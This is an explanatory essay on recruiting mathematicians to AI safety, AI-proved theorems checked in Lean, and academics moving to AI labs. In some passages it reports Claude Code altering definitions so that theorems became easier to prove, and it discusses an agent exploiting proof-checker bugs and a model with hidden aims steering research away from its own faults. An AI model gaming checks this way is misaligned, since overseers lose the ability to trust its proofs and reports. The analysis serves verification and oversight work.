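One reader of the strategy update disagreed, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, and progress came quickly once someone dropped the assumption. The analogy is a bit convenient, since most stuck fields don't get a breakthrough like Einstein's. But if the estimate is roughly right, MIRI's disappointment is weak evidence about what a larger and more varied group of mathematicians could do.

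### Asking Terence Tao

Some people in AI safety thought the field needed better mathematicians more than it needed more of them. They repeatedly mentioned Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Yudkowsky had written that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to work on the problem. But advisers kept telling Yudkowsky that money can't get people of that calibre to work on problems that don't interest them.

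In June 2022, a forum user called P. asked whether anyone had tried to recruit mathematicians to safety problems, and posted a draft email to Terence Tao for comment. The post described only one approach, an informal one by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a team to be assembled as AI neared human level, but he hadn't quite told Tao the full plan.

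Most of the replies advised against sending the draft. One called it pushy because it told Tao what was important without giving him a reason to trust the sender's judgement. Another pointed out that Tao already gets blog comments from cranks who insist he is wasting his time, and sensibly ignores them. Several worried that clumsy emails would use up his patience before someone credible got in touch. One commenter preferred Maxim Kontsevich as the person to contact. On a 2014 panel of eminent mathematicians, Kontsevich was the only one who thought AI might match people at mathematics within the panelists' lifetimes, and he had also wondered whether working on it was immoral.

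P. then learned that someone with a much better chance would contact Tao soon. When a reader later asked for news, nobody had any. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the discussion about how mathematicians respond to recruitment, though it shows a good deal about how the safety community imagined them.

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggested a prestigious fellowship paying, for example, $5 million for a year's work on alignment, possibly starting with a two-week retreat. Colbourn asked people and organisations that could have run such a scheme, but none was interested enough to take it on.

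Yudkowsky objected to this sort of plan on the grounds that famous geniuses usually come from fields where it's quickly clear whether a result is good. He thought they might do worse without that feedback, and that the people paying them couldn't tell whether their work was good. Colbourn replied that someone should at least try. The commercial precedents are mixed. Huawei hired four Fields medallists, but Colbourn notes that they all carried on with work close to their earlier research.

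The one documented success from this period is Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist. Aaronson had said that only an irresistible technical problem would draw him in. After commenters on his blog asked what it would take, Jan Leike of OpenAI made him a serious offer, and in June 2022 Aaronson announced that he would spend a year there working on safety. *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a forum discussion, quotes the projects he was considering, including a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong query could kill you and an account of when a weaker agent can verify the behaviour of a stronger one.

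A graduate student in mathematics started that discussion, wanting to work on AI safety but only able to do so if the mathematics was beautiful. None of the roughly five papers the student had read appealed. The student answered "maybe" to some suggestions, such as logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, but felt that the mathematics in others was an afterthought. One person explained that the field mostly needed theory builders, who turn messy questions into definitions, whereas the student was a problem solver. That person advised checking back later, when there would be more problems to solve.

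### Invitations to the profession

Since 2024, most invitations to work on AI safety have come from mathematicians. On 31 October that year, Levine gave a talk called "Math for AI Safety" at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Its running example was activated random walk, a model from probability in which wandering particles stop and set each other moving again. Levine used it to show what language models could and couldn't do in reasoning and programming, which an audience of mathematicians could judge for themselves, then turned to research that might help with alignment.

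The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute went further with a six-week programme from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Its organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so, so they made it a main aim to articulate guiding questions with help from people at the forefront of AI development. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about interpretability, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser spoke about proofs and trust, and Edmund Lau of UK AISI answered questions about the field.

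The programme helped people in the field exchange ideas, but many of the main speakers already worked on AI. Kosoy gave seven of the talks. The published schedule doesn't show how many newcomers came or what they did next, so it isn't enough to judge whether the programme succeeded at recruitment.

Levine's MAIS repository is meant to give problem solvers what the graduate student couldn't find in 2022. While he was writing his survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he organised into eight research agendas and released during the 2026 discussion. AI models can now produce well-posed problems far faster than MIRI's workshops did, but someone still has to decide which are worth solving.

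Lack of interest may no longer be the main obstacle to recruiting mathematicians. A mathematical physicist who was leaving a postdoc for safety work said in the same discussion that Resolution, a new research organisation, had stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because it had received too many.

### Does a definition lose the point?

The objections in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* would apply even if recruitment went perfectly. One commenter compared agent foundations with computability theory, where most questions are hopeless because programs are so varied and complicated, and researchers make progress by sticking to areas with enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, for example in MIRI's early work on whether an AI can trust a successor it has designed. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these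 problems agreed with the commenter.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who attended the 2017 workshop as a MIRI researcher, was more pessimistic. He doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because people rarely keep a large question open for years without replacing it with a more convenient one. In his rough judgement, even three times the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem.

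Another participant thought more highly of mathematicians. He or she saw inventing languages for things nobody could previously discuss as a central part of their job, and proofs as only one product of it. If that is right, the fact that a problem is ill-defined is a reason to recruit them.

Research on causality is a good example for the optimists. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether people could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed that observation is sometimes enough. MIRI took this as a model for its own research.

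Suppose half the patients with a disease have a mild form and half have a severe one. A fifth of the patients with the mild form and four fifths of those with the severe form take a drug.

| Form of the disease | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 40% |

The drug helps both groups. Yet only 58% of all the patients who take it recover, compared with 72% of those who don't, because most of those who take it are severely ill. In Pearl's theory, one draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, severity has an arrow to the drug and another to recovery, and the drug has an arrow to recovery. To find the drug's effect, one deletes the arrow from severity to the drug, as if someone had handed it out without looking at the patients. If everyone took it, the recovery rate would be

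½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%

and if nobody did, it would be 60%. This is what a randomised trial would find, provided the diagram is right. The definition does leave something out, since data alone often can't establish the diagram. But it keeps what people wanted from the word "cause", and AI safety has benefited directly. Richens and Everitt's theorem about recovering an agent's beliefs from its choices depends on this notion of an intervention.

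There has been less progress on counterlogicals, such as the sceptical commenter's example of a program giving an output it doesn't in fact give. Programs that reason about their own code seem to need them. Say a program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If its code makes it take the $5, then "it takes the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. So "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. A badly designed program could find a proof of this sentence, take the $5 because of it, and so make the sentence true.

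Deleting an arrow from the causal graph doesn't obviously help here. A doctor can give a drug regardless of how severe the illness is, but nobody can make the same program give a different answer to the same input. Logical induction doesn't remove the difficulty either, because once the program's answer is known, the probability of any other answer falls towards zero.

The main difference between the two cases is that researchers could test Pearl's definition against experiments, but they have nothing comparable for counterlogicals. Kosoy tried to get around this in a Sydney talk on Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor rewards or penalises an agent according to a forecast of the agent's choice. The talk treated the paradox as a reinforcement learning problem, where rewards give an agent some evidence about which policies work. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's abstract,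 this "dissolves the confusion (or at least reduces it)".

Researchers can test answers to many of Levine's problems on small networks, but it is still unclear whether those answers carry over to a frontier model. Benson-Tilsen's complaint about convenient substitutes is hardest to answer on this point.

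## If AI proves theorems, what is left for mathematicians to do on safety?

Mathematicians can still choose which statements about AI systems are worth proving, and check that a formal statement means what people intended. AI models already do some of the choosing and a growing share of the proving. By December 2026 they had settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

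OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorems formalised by October, including a Navier–Stokes theorem in which a fluid under an outside force develops infinite speeds.

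On 6 October OpenAI announced a much larger batch of results, all from one internal model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the batch, out of about 4,000 the model tried. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. An average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

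Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a result about the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The result is that if the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix is written as the determinant of a second matrix, the size of the second matrix must grow at least as fast as *n*³. Seven weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported. These proofs imply that the second matrix must eventually be larger than any fixed power of *n*.

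The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

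The Riemann hypothesis is slightly connected to AI safety through an example about prime factors from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Proving the hypothesis does not change ARC's estimate in that example. ARC's main difficulty is with trained networks, where nobody yet knows what to prove.

### An audit that found an old gap

Levine says that in July 2026 the Anthropic model Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night while he slept. At ten minutes a page, a mathematician would need about 33 hours to read them. Levine had Sol, an OpenAI model, check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting list for the MAIS repository.

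The audit also exposed a gap in the proof of Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch circulated in 2016 and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. In the acknowledgements of the 2016 version, Critch thanks several people, including the future Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, for conversations that helped to sanity-check the ideas. Levine reports that Sol found the gap in the published proof while examining an early form of MAIS-01. Sol also proposed a repair, and on 28 July Critch posted a corrected hypothesis.

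According to Levine's statement of MAIS-01, applying the theorem to a particular proof system requires an "internal domination". This appears to mean that the system itself must prove that one function eventually outgrows another. It isn't enough for this to be true, or provable from outside the system, because much of the argument takes place inside it. A human referee could plausibly miss the difference between what is true and what the system can prove.

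A proof checker would have caught the missing assumption, because the step that needs it would not compile. The Lean version by Duclaux and colleagues does compile. Where the outcome of a match between two programs depends on an unsolved question about proof lengths, their theorem includes that dependence as an explicit condition.

The MAIS repository holds open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts, and anyone can submit solutions, corrections or new problems. Mario Brčić maintains a companion collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which contains Lean proofs of results relevant to safety and verdicts on submitted solutions to MAIS problems. All eight problems in Levine's survey were still open when he revised it on 13 September, and no solution has become well known since.

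That is a little surprising, given what AI was solving elsewhere. At $1,000 each, eight results like OpenAI's would cost $8,000. One reason may be that outsiders can't use OpenAI's internal model, and even that model made no progress on more than nine tenths of the problems it tried. Some MAIS problems are also not fully specified. MAIS-07 requires finding the right definition of a learning coefficient at a saddle point before proving a theorem. A model can propose ten definitions in a minute, but someone then has to decide which, if any, suits the theory.

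### Questions now, proofs later

Some people in AI safety want to prepare for stronger provers by writing the questions first. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, suggests stating safety conjectures formally now and using a lot of AI computing to solve them later. This appeals because the computing may become available suddenly, while people need time to write good definitions. If a model that could settle most well-posed questions appeared next year, it would help safety researchers only with the questions they had ready.

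Question banks of this sort already existed in 2025. Kumar's mailing-list appeal, which began that July, collected safety problems in ordinary language for a conference, including questions about heuristic arguments, singular learning theory and oversight. Google DeepMind launched a formal bank, formal-conjectures, but it covers mathematics in general. According to *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, the bank's official goals are to test automated provers, make the meaning of conjectures precise, and show which definitions Lean's main library, Mathlib, still lacks.

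Tau Ceti is a Lean library of general mathematics in which people direct and review the plans and AI systems write all the code. A safety library could divide the work the same way.

A bank of safety questions could also make AI more capable. DeepMind built its bank partly as a benchmark, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that Lean's proof checks could serve as rewards for training future provers. This risk seems small for a few dozen safety problems, since the labs already have far larger sources of checkable mathematics, but it would be a more serious objection to a big programme. Investment in Lean also won't help safety on its own. *July-October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*, a forum newsletter, warns that the venture capital flowing into formal methods "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default", and that people have to direct the provers at safety problems.

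### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example of a faulty formal statement. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

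This mistake would come to light quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A specification that is too easy to satisfy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that an AI purchasing agent never overspends, and writes the requirement as

budget − spent ≥ 0

If the amounts are natural numbers, Lean defines 100 − 150 as 0, since there are no negative natural numbers. The requirement then holds whatever the agent spends, so a one-line proof of it passes the checker even though the agent can empty the account.

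Models sometimes make this kind of change themselves. The Manifund proposal reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally altered a definition so that a theorem became easier to prove. Lean accepts the result because the new proof is a valid proof of the new statement.

Lean code can also prove less than its readers assume. Around 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

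The work of checking a statement depends on how many definitions it needs. The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case, because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, is at the other extreme. The definitions behind its statement take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

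That evidence is good for a classification with a long list of exceptional cases, where a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker for a safety specification, because a careless one, like the budget rule, tends to be easier to prove. The Manifund proposal recommends that people write the statements when these are short compared with their proofs. The heating controller's specification and most of the MAIS problems are short in this sense. A statement that a general assistant never causes a catastrophe would have to define catastrophe and include a model of the world, and could easily be too long for a person to check.

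Speed makes this worse, because later theorems reuse earlier definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support using AI to formalise mathematics on a large scale, but they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They expect that doing it badly would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

### Can models choose the problems too?

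The history of MAIS is awkward for anyone who wants people to choose the problems. A model drafted them, and another model judged whether they mattered for safety. Levine supplied the survey's structure and edited the drafts extensively, so it also reflects his judgement.

It is hard to tell how well the models judged relevance. Levine doesn't report how many problems failed the audit, or whether a person who read the same pages would have agreed with Sol. The audit's clearest success was finding the gap in Critch's proof, which is a problem of correctness, not relevance. Relevance can be harder to judge from a problem's wording. For example, MAIS-03 is a well-posed question about the best possible dictionary of concepts, but Plascencia's experiment suggests that the autoencoders people train may not find that dictionary.

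Models will probably get better at choosing problems too, so a division of labour based on what AI can't do may not last long. A more durable reason for people to keep choosing is that the relevance of a safety problem depends on what they want to protect. That is partly a choice among values, as it was for the recommender that was supposed to benefit its users. A model with a hidden aim might also steer research away from its own faults, even if every problem it proposed was open, well posed and interesting. Using one company's model to audit another's, as Levine did, offers some protection, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

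### Is it circular to rely on AI for safety proofs?

If an AI system proves that another AI system is safe, and nobody can read the proof, a proof checker removes most of the worry about relying on it. The checker applies fixed rules to each step, so people have to trust the checker and the statement being proved, but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, which became a concern in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in it. A bug might let a false proof through, and an AI agent might find it easier to exploit one than to prove a hard theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical and reports seeing no agent try such an exploit without being asked.

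Part of the remedy looks circular. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker that Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. A month later, con-leche was among the programs that checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents an early set of those checks, which Andrew Sutherland ran with Claude Code.

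The checking isn't circular, though, because Lean's official kernel checked both con-leche's consistency proof and the Riemann proof. Other checkers, written by outside programmers in different languages, also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported file. Independent checking can be harder than this. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

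Some assumption always remains because of Löb's theorem. A system that proved its own consistency would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. It would therefore also prove the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The proof about con-leche has to assume that something else is consistent, in this case a version of set theory. That assumption seems a minor worry next to the chance that a safety specification is wrong.

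Checkers also can't assess evidence for safety that isn't a proof, such as experiments on trained models. And they can't tell whether a statement is the intended one unless someone supplies the intended one separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Most safety theorems have no such file. Mathematicians could write those files now, before there is an incentive for any prover to use an easier definition.

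## How many academics move to AI labs, and by what routes?

Nobody has a complete count, but professors are probably a small share of the people who move from universities to AI companies. Journalists have counted dozens of professors at the leading labs, whereas hundreds of people a year go into industry straight after a PhD in AI. Mathematicians are especially hard to count because most of the data come from computer science.

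### Professors who left or took leave

In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors from leading US universities who had left or taken leave for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google DeepMind. The magazine also roughly tallied current and former professors at four leading AI companies and found more than 80, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The larger count can include people who moved years ago, so it doesn't show how many move each year.

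Neither number is a rate. Calculating a rate from the 22 would require deciding which professors could have moved. A denominator limited to computer scientists would leave out many of the people the labs now hire, while including every professor would make the loss look negligible.

The labs recruit from a wide range of fields. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays an American news report naming four people who moved between March and July 2026. The computer scientists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, the physicist Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. *AI poaching*, a July 2026 Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review, adds three leading economics professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired since May to study AI's effect on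 jobs.

The best-known mathematician to move was Jacob Tsimerman, who went from the University of Toronto to OpenAI's safety division. A count of US universities would leave him out. Other mathematicians have gone to start-ups that build AI for mathematics. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, went to Axiom Math, the company that formalised the classification of finite simple groups. A count limited to four big companies leaves out such moves, even though they also take mathematicians from universities.

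Some of these people may come back. Andrew Hall and Chad Jones of Stanford's business school are away this academic year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). But Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, decided to give up his post at Illinois after going on leave to Anthropic, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom 张 quotes, expects most colleagues who took leave for a lab to stay there, though it is too early to check this for the 2026 group.

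Professors can also work at a university and an AI lab at the same time. Before ChatGPT, many corporate labs let established academics keep a part-time university post. Professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether these arrangements had become rarer. It isn't obvious whether a professor who still teaches one day a week should count as having left.

### Payroll records for 42,000 researchers

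The best data on rates come from tax and employment records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published papers to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019. The share of academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. If nobody returned, about 11% would leave within five years at the earlier rate and about 16% at the later one. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate reached 6.6%, at which nearly 30% would leave within five years.

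The 3.4% rate covers more than professors leaving for AI labs. "Academics" here means anyone with a published paper whose main job is at a university, including adjunct teachers and many doctoral students, and "industry" means every employer outside higher education. For example, researchers over 45 who left were more likely than younger ones to go into health care.

After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, the yearly rate at which researchers under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms didn't change. About 70% of all those who left academia were still in industry five years later. We can't use that figure to predict how many professors will return from leave in 2027, because many of the people in the data probably had no permanent post to go back to.

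The records also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before OpenAI and Anthropic became large employers. The study defines an established firm as one that is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees, so neither company would have qualified.

### Where new PhDs go

More recent numbers for new PhDs suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a yearly survey of computing departments to report the first jobs of people who finished a PhD in AI in the United States or Canada.

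| Year | New AI PhDs with known jobs | To industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2017 | 178 | 116 | 60 | 65% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The share of graduates going to industry peaked in 2022 and had returned to its 2017 level by 2024. Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to the brain drain story and says that all the growth since 2022 has gone to academia, though in its own data academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, industry 8 and government 6.

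Claims of a drain to industry often rely on older editions of the same index. A July 2026 article in 爱范儿 uses the 2022 figures and gives the industry share as 70.7%. This probably differs from 77% because the denominator can include or exclude graduates who are unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. Either way, the share peaked in 2022, so figures that stop there leave out the later decline.

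I wouldn't conclude from the table that universities are winning, though.

 

Companies may have been hiring fewer beginners. According to data from the investment firm SignalFire, cited by 爱范儿, new graduates made up 7% of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. Data on graduates' first jobs also doesn't show how many established professors leave academia.

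Across computing as a whole, the share of new PhDs going into industry has hardly changed. The Computing Research Association, which runs the survey, followed 63 academic units that reported every year. Of their new PhDs with known US or other employment, 60.4% went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. But these units awarded about 50% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020, so many more people went into industry. On average, only about 73% of US institutions respond to the survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

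None of these figures covers PhDs from mathematics departments. For example, a topologist who joins OpenAI straight after a doctorate would not be included in the table or in a count of professors.

### Moves between labs

Much of the news about AI talent concerns people who left universities long ago. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. The analysis excludes managers, executives and interns, and may miss staff with little public presence.

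Some hiring by AI labs moves people between companies rather than out of universities. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, was among those who moved to Anthropic. DeepMind still hired about two people for every one it lost, down from about twelve in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost.

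The analysis is more useful here as a measure of scale. Even if all of The Atlantic's 80 or so professors held research jobs of the kind Zeki tracks, they would be fewer than one in 200 of the 20,900. A refusal by professors alone would therefore barely reduce the labs' headcount. It might matter more than their numbers would imply, because a professor can lead a team and students notice where their supervisors go.

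### Students and postdocs

The people most likely to move are also the easiest to miss. Counts of professors and new PhDs leave out doctoral students who drop out to join a company. Payroll records include these students only if they had published a paper and held a university job that the records cover, and some stipends don't count as jobs.

Universities have begun to plan for these losses when assessing applicants, which they would hardly have done a few years earlier. The Information describes how Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, had to weigh applicants' qualifications against the chance that they would soon leave for a corporate AI job.

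A count of professors or of new graduates would also leave out postdocs, such as the mathematical physicist mentioned earlier, who was leaving a postdoc for safety work.

### Routes into safety work

Students, recent graduates and people changing careers can start working on AI safety through several training programmes, which differ mainly in how much participants are expected to know already.

- ARENA is a full-time course of about a month in London. It teaches the programming skills that safety research requires, such as training small language models and looking inside them.
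- SPAR is part-time and remote. It pairs participants with a mentor for a research project lasting a few months, so a graduate student can try safety research without leaving a degree.
- MATS is a full-time research programme, mostly in Berkeley and London, in which participants work with an established researcher for about three months.
- The Iliad Intensive is aimed most directly at mathematicians. It teaches the theoretical side of alignment to people with strong training in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.
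- The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people to do safety research with Anthropic's staff for several months. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the first group, in 2025.

MATS has said that about 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety. This figure combines people at labs with people at non-profits, universities and government institutes, so it doesn't show what share went to labs. It also doesn't measure the programme's effect, because MATS chooses from applicants who already want to do this work, and some of them would have entered the field without it. A fair test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

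A mathematician might also skip the programmes. Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI after a direct offer, and others start with an open problem from a collection like Levine's.

### How many people work on technical safety?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, and about 500 more on governance and other non-technical work. Lab employees are the hardest to count because many of them work partly on safety. Including or excluding engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests, for example, could change the total by hundreds.

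If the technical group grew by between a fifth and a half in the following year, it would have had roughly 720 to 900 people in late 2026. The share who came from mathematics is closer to a guess. Assuming it was between a tenth and a fifth, the number would be between about 70 (a tenth of 720) and 180 (a fifth of 900). The answer depends a lot on what "from mathematics" means, because many safety researchers have a first degree in the subject but far fewer have held a research post in a mathematics department.

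Even the upper end is small compared with the 20,900 research and engineering staff in Zeki's data. If the true number of mathematicians is around 100, adding ten would be noticeable in a way that adding ten engineers at the large AI companies would not.

### Why people go

Pay is the easiest motive to measure. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars. That gap had grown fivefold since 2001. The gap is much smaller for more typical researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry ended up earning about 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. Hardly anyone gets a package like the $250 million offer mentioned in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

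Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly come to worry that new staff join for the pay and not the mission, although recruits to safety teams might be expected to care less about money. The Next Web responds that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

Professors who move tend to give computing power as their reason. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to leave a company's resources and return to supervising students who have little equipment. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley went to DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most capable models requires. This reason should matter less to pure mathematicians, because many of the problems in Levine's collection need only a laptop or no computer at all.

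Access to unreleased models may attract mathematicians more. OpenAI's batch of several hundred results came from a model that outsiders couldn't use. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar point out that lab staff work with models months ahead of the public ones. In a field changing that fast, a few months of early access can decide who proves a theorem first.

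Some people are also leaving because academic jobs look less secure. The Association of American Universities describes a survey of young US scientists in which the share who thought they would probably stay in academia fell from 66% to 44% in six months, after the new administration began to disrupt research. The researchers asked about both times in the same survey, so the 66% relies on memory, which worry may have distorted, but a drop of 22 percentage points is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

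Academics also have reasons to stay in academia. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, and Zeki's researchers think this made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to do open research.

### What universities lose

Three years after moving to industry, researchers wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than one would expect from similar researchers who changed universities. They also obtained several times as many patents, though from a low starting point. Over roughly two decades, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of AI papers rose by only 5.

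Useful science can continue even when academics publish fewer papers. AlphaFold, built by the company DeepMind, predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and saved biologists a great deal of work. But companies rarely replace the teaching lost when academics leave. Students told The Atlantic that some courses had stopped because the professor was on leave at an AI firm. Doctoral students can lose their supervisor, who would also have written their references, halfway through a thesis.

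Academics' moves to AI labs may also hurt open models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo went to Meta. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries that departures to companies with closed models will make it harder for Western open models to compete with Chinese ones.

The loss of independent expertise is harder to measure, but it may be the most serious one for safety. The economists whom Google and Anthropic hired will write research on the effects of their employers' own products for governments to read. Frazier and Chandar fear that society will run short of people who understand AI well enough to govern it and don't work for the companies that build it. The same concern applies to mathematicians if, as Green argues, they are to be credible witnesses about AI, because a witness on a lab's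 payroll is easier to dismiss.

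## Is safety work better done inside a lab or outside it?

Mathematicians can do most theoretical safety work outside a lab, and they keep more independence there. Work on the newest models is harder to do outside a lab, because usually only the companies that train them have the weights and training records. For someone who could do either, the choice depends largely on whether joining a lab for the sake of safety would mostly help the lab.

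### What academic recruits do

Thirteen academics whose moves to AI companies became public give a rough picture. The work of eight of them is clear enough to classify.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Safety | Scott Aaronson, Boaz Barak and Jacob Tsimerman (OpenAI), Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind) |
| AI for mathematics and science | Sébastien Bubeck, Mehtaab Sawhney and Ernest Ryu (OpenAI), Ken Ono (Axiom Math) |
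| Employer known, role unclear | Maissam Barkeshli and Ben Levinstein (Anthropic), Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li (Meta), Rahul Jain (Google DeepMind) |

The even split between the first two rows means little, because the table covers only the thirteen people whose moves made news. That selection probably also explains why none of them is known to work on ordinary capabilities research, such as training the next general-purpose model.

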